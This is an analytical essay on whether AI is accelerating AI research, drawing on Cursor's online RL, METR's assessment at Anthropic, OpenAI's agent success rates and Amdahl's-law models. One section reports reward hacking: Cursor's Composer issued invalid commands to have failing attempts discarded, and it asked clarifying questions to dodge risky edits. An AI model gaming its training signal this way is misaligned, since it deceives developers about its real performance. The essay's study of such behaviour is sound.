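In the time a six-month trial takes, a model could go through a ten-second check about 1.6 million times, with each attempt building on the result of the one before. The table shows how long the waiting alone would take, for several wait times, in a run of 10,400 rounds, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

| Wait for each result | Rounds in six months | Waiting time for 10,400 rounds |
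|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.6 million | 29 hours |
| 2 hours | 2,190 | 2.4 years |
| 1 month | 6 | 867 years |
| 6 months | 1 | 5,200 years |

Since nobody would train a model on 10,400 consecutive trials, a developer would do most of the training on a quick substitute for the trial. The model could then learn to exploit the substitute's flaws over up to 1.6 million rounds before the trial could expose them.

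### Models that learned from their users

Cursor published an unusually clear account of training on live use in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned the programmers' reactions into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

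0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to speak up only when p is above 25%.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could calculate the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers worked much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions. Most of the gain seems to have come from the model learning when not to make a suggestion. This helps anyone trying to concentrate, but it's weak evidence that the model got better at programming.

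In March 2026, Cursor reported using the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. The team thought live use was worth the trouble because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers.

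Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail the task. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems. Its staff expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but more informative because users will be judging a finished result.

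The gains from live use were small, and Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulation. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes further pretraining on code followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in close imitations of the real editor.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from a simpler method at Tencent. The company trained a code-completion model on what its developers ended up writing where the model had made a suggestion, and the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The training target was the developers' finished code, so an editor that recorded programmers at work, with no AI in it, could have collected much of the same material, although the paper presents the method as learning from deployment. The main training also used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, and the team kept improving how it extracted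 and filtered the data, so the steady rise doesn't show what five months of accumulating feedback would do.

Meta's character models got their main reward from hired annotators, but they depended on live use for fresh conversations to train on and for tests of whether the training had worked. Nie and colleagues released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and tested each on users for a week. Seven increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged. Training on conversations with the latest model, rather than on older conversations, raised the same measure by 10.6% in a direct comparison.

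Nie and colleagues decided against using users' reactions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, because people often gave a thumbs-up to the model's goodbye at the end of a chat and skipped the useful question that had come earlier. Another Meta team had run into this problem when it trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more hearts in a live test but scored worse on helpfulness, and too much of this training taught models to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

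### What could replace wider deployment

Forecasters can reply that chat services already supply vast amounts of feedback, as Alexander argued about ChatGPT. Users don't have to rate anything. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows the model a user's next message, works out how the model would have answered if it had seen that message first, and trains it towards that answer. This works for tasks whose results a user can judge during the conversation, such as explaining an idea or drafting an email.

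Real use supplies less useful feedback than the number of conversations suggests. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. *WildReward* (2026), a study of real chats, found that most neutral follow-up messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and that some complaints were about requests the model had been right to refuse.

Chat feedback also leaves out much professional work. Wall (2026), in *The great personal data training pipeline*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, although employees paste work documents into personal accounts. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the company running the model usually can't see what happens after a chat. For example, someone who asks for help with a contract is unlikely to return two years later to report that it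 failed in court.

Meta's character models are good evidence that hired experts could stand in for users. Meta used annotators' preferences to guide training, and real users then engaged more with seven of the eight new versions. Experts can also convey professional standards that nobody has written down. But they can't supply results they don't know, such as what customers will want next year. In Meta's advertising test, the model trained on clicks beat one trained to imitate selected ads, some of them written by contractors. The two models also differed in training method, so the clicks may not explain the whole difference.

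The remaining reply is that a company's internal use may be enough. Tencent's results support this for programming. When it trained a model on its own developers' work, the acceptance rate among outside customers also rose, from 25.0% to 37.6%. Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for code, and for some marketing, communications and legal work. The same applies to AI research, but not to farming or running a restaurant, which AI companies don't do.

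Reed suggests that an AI company might build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. The company would no longer have to wait for other firms to adopt its models, but it would still have to wait for machines to wear out and customers to come back, and it would need a lot of money. A commenter on his essay proposed a cheaper route, in which companies first deploy AI where that is easy, perhaps in online business software, and use the data to make models more general. This would take much less deployment than Reed expects, provided that what a model learns from business software also helps it in a hospital.

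## Whether AI research can speed up inside the lab

The forecasters' loop requires AI to automate only one occupation, AI research, because a company doesn't need a model that can run a farm or a restaurant to build a better model. If AI can do that research, a company could use the resulting models to work on learning other occupations from less data. If it can't, human researchers will keep limiting the pace, however good the models get at graded work. Evidence about AI research therefore bears on this dispute more directly than evidence about law or medicine, and some of it came from inside the companies in the autumn of 2026.

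### Which parts have a quick check

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Quick checks are most common in the building and running phases. For example, an agent that rewrites training code to make it faster can run the old and new versions, confirm that they produce the same numbers, and compare their speeds, often within minutes.

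As Greenblatt noted, checking a change to a full-scale training run takes an expensive experiment. A lab can hardly check its choice of research direction, because after spending a year on one idea, it doesn't find out what the idea it passed over would have led to.

According to *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly expects research that aims to improve a metric to be the easiest to automate, ordinary experimental science to be harder, and conceptual work, where researchers can only think about the problem, to be the hardest. AI researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, also thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most predicted that AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would speed up their field significantly.

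### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether that speed-up had happened. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and records of computing power, headcount and AI use. They interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask to try the unreleased models and were not given the chance.

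METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

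The public evidence consists mainly of an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gives 1.4. The index alone therefore doesn't establish that the rate doubled, and METR's estimate is a judgment based partly on evidence it couldn't publish.

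A critic can accept the estimate in full because it concerns well-specified tasks. Models might be getting better at gradeable work twice as fast as before while their research proposals improve at the old rate. The "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe would then be widening faster, and the models would still lack the judgment that the loop requires.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest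 factor.

Employees who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR was describing people who do research faster with AI's help, which is at most an early stage of recursive self-improvement.

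Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't see the analysis behind that finding. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. His reason is plausible, and if it is true, some of the hidden evidence is quite specific about what works. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

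METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up that year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

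### A late gain from reinforcement learning?

Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster in late 2025 because the company got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. This is the best rival to the explanation that AI sped up the research. After METR's report, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar change earlier. Their scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

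If so, the doubling is evidence that training on verifiable tasks works, but it is little evidence either way on whether models are now improving their successors. OpenAI's trend is a natural test of this, because its researchers also use coding agents all day. If AI assistance alone can double the pace, that trend should eventually bend upwards a second time. On nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, each company's trend has bent upwards only once so far.

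METR allows that other factors mattered in late 2025, which leaves some room for this explanation. A new training method might have started the acceleration, and AI assistance might have kept it going. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation.

Model size may also account for part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart on the assumption that the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of models, caused a sudden jump. The data then fit well if progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump with no lasting change of pace, and dprkay's version still includes a lasting change, but a smaller one.

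### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

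In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

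Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that Anthropic had published a document only the day before judging, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns the company's general direction and the second concerns a single model.

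The announcement therefore shows that people with access to all the redacted evidence expect AI to double the pace of progress, and were willing to tell investors so in a legal document, but it doesn't add a second measurement of a doubling to METR's finding.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has published more about individual tasks. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, from 6 September 2026, it reported that agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent use was spending over $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's phases of research and found that use had grown in every phase since January. Writing research and infrastructure code, the largest category in January, had kept growing. High-level planning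 remained a minimal share, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

These figures measure activity, and an agent can work for three days without producing anything useful. Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI published some on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

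How much time an agent with a 46% success rate saves depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose that a task would take a researcher three hours, that briefing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and that the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. The average time is then 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes instead of 180, so the work goes about 1.5 times as fast. But if briefing and checking take two hours, the average rises to about 217 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. Quick checking matters here as much as it does in training, because it lets people save time with an unreliable agent.

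The results also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Inference code has good automatic measures, such as speed and whether the output stays the same, which suggests that verifiability alone does not predict what agents can do. The InnovationEval results also suggest that having a score helps, but that a task with one can still be too hard for agents.

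All these figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Researchers presumably delegate tasks that agents seem likely to manage, so the success rate on AI research as a whole is probably lower than the 46% on delegated tasks. These choices can also hide progress. If researchers give a better agent harder tasks of the same length, the success rate rises less than the agent's ability does, and could even fall. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving old and new models the same random sample of tasks, including ones that nobody had thought of delegating.

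OpenAI's method has other weaknesses. For its September figures, it used an AI agent to classify the sessions, sorted tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Open-ended tasks are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the success rates probably describe the work that is easier to check.

### Thirty-three times too long?

Naam compared these internal records with the time horizons inferred from benchmarks. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which he took from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

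Naam estimated the time horizons that he compares with the companies' data by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's index into the horizons that METR would be expected to find. Any error in the conversion affects the ratio, as does the choice of model. The ratios of 33 and 41 come from comparing each company's internal data with a projection for the same model. When Naam instead used the best model available on 1 September, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours and the ratios were 133 and 177, roughly four times as large.

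Those last figures imply internal 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Such short horizons seem hard to reconcile with agents completing 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. Impossible internal tasks may explain much of the discrepancy, according to one of the replies Naam discusses in an addendum. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or describe a task too poorly for anyone to complete it. METR's tasks, by contrast, are meant to be solvable.

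A small model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share u of the tasks is impossible, and that the agent's success rate on tasks of length t is

(1 − u) / (1 + t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon on the possible ones. Choose h so that the agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks. If every task is possible, the 80% horizon comes out at 38 minutes. If 10% are impossible, it falls to 24 minutes, and if 15% are, to 13 minutes, close to OpenAI's figure. If 20% are impossible, no task is short enough for an 80% success rate, and the horizon is zero. With 15% impossible, the horizon on the tasks that somebody could do would be four times the measured one, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about eightfold.

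The 15% figure is invented, and real success rates may fall with length in some other way. But the 80% horizon is clearly a fragile measure for messy work, and a 50% horizon would give a fairer comparison. An eightfold gap would still be large, and it would fit the earlier evidence that models do worse on real work than on tests with clean instructions and automatic grading.

Naam also considers the reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. He has little data on Anthropic because it has not published comparable figures, and METR's estimate concerns only Anthropic, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Even within one company, agents could fail at most long tasks and still greatly speed up research if the researchers can quickly spot the failures.

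### How much the slow parts hold back the rest

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share f of the work runs s times faster, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 80% of AI research ran 100 times faster, research overall would run 4.8 times faster. If only 50% did, it would run about twice as fast. Speeding up the fast part further would hardly help, because even if it took no time, research overall would run only 5 times faster in the first case and twice as fast in the second.

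In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan use the law to describe a world where many bottlenecks remain and are hard to remove, so that even making the work that suits AI a hundred times faster would speed up research only slightly overall. They don't claim to know that we live in that world. They think the most likely bottleneck is the judgment that open-ended research requires, which the agents in their shadow evaluations lacked, but they also mention computing power.

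Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks METR's result already rules out the strongest version of this argument, in which more research labour is useless without more computing power, and vice versa. If that version were right, extra labour from AI should have made little difference at Anthropic, because the company's computing power had not begun to grow faster. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that progress doubled anyway.

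Amdahl's law allows a doubling, however, as long as at least half of the work has sped up. A lab that has automated exactly half its work and reached its limit would now look the same as a lab that has just begun to speed up 95% of its work. Davidson accepts something close to this. He always thought it more plausible that computing power would become a bottleneck later on, and METR's result barely changed his mind. He also suggests that many new algorithms may work only at larger scales, so a lab would need ever larger training runs to find them.

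His argument depends on AI labour having caused the doubling. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused it, the doubling is no evidence against a bottleneck in computing power. It would instead mean that the same amount of research was producing more progress. Davidson says that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up, but doubts that AI labour is the reason, has to believe more strongly that research effort pays off well.

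He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating by itself with computing power held fixed, because each improvement in the models would have to produce enough extra research to bring about a larger improvement. Even without this acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

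Cotra estimates how much more productive labour must be to produce the doubling. If better algorithms and more training compute contribute equally to progress, as in *AI 2027*, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times. She also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Labour must then be four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because researchers have been using up the easy ideas faster, which she notes is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

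Cotra's square root and Amdahl's law predict nearly the same speedup today but very different ones over the next few years. The table shows how fast algorithms would improve, compared with the pace before AI, as people's own work speeds up. The figures for Amdahl's law assume that the rest of the time is spent waiting for experiments, which AI doesn't shorten.

| Speed-up of people's work | Amdahl's law, half the time is waiting | Amdahl's law, a fifth is waiting | Square root of labour |
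|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 5.0 | 32 |

Cotra's range of two to three is too uncertain to rule out any of the columns. The predictions differ widely only once AI has made labour far more productive than it is now. If the pace of progress levels off while agents keep improving, that would favour Kapoor and Narayanan. If the pace keeps rising while computing power grows at its old rate, the limits are further away than they suggest.

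The waiting time could also shrink. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats limited computing power and the months it takes to train each new model as the two main obstacles to runaway progress. It suggests that better algorithms could get around both, since they have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Efficiency is also among the most verifiable goals in the field, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that progress on it has been rapid.

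More efficient experiments would make a model's poor judgment less of a problem, though they would not improve that judgment. A lab that can run ten times as many small experiments can try many mediocre ideas and keep the few that work, as Anthropic's researchers have begun to do. This works less well for ideas whose value becomes clear only in a full-scale training run, because a lab can do only a few of those and somebody still has to choose which ideas to include.
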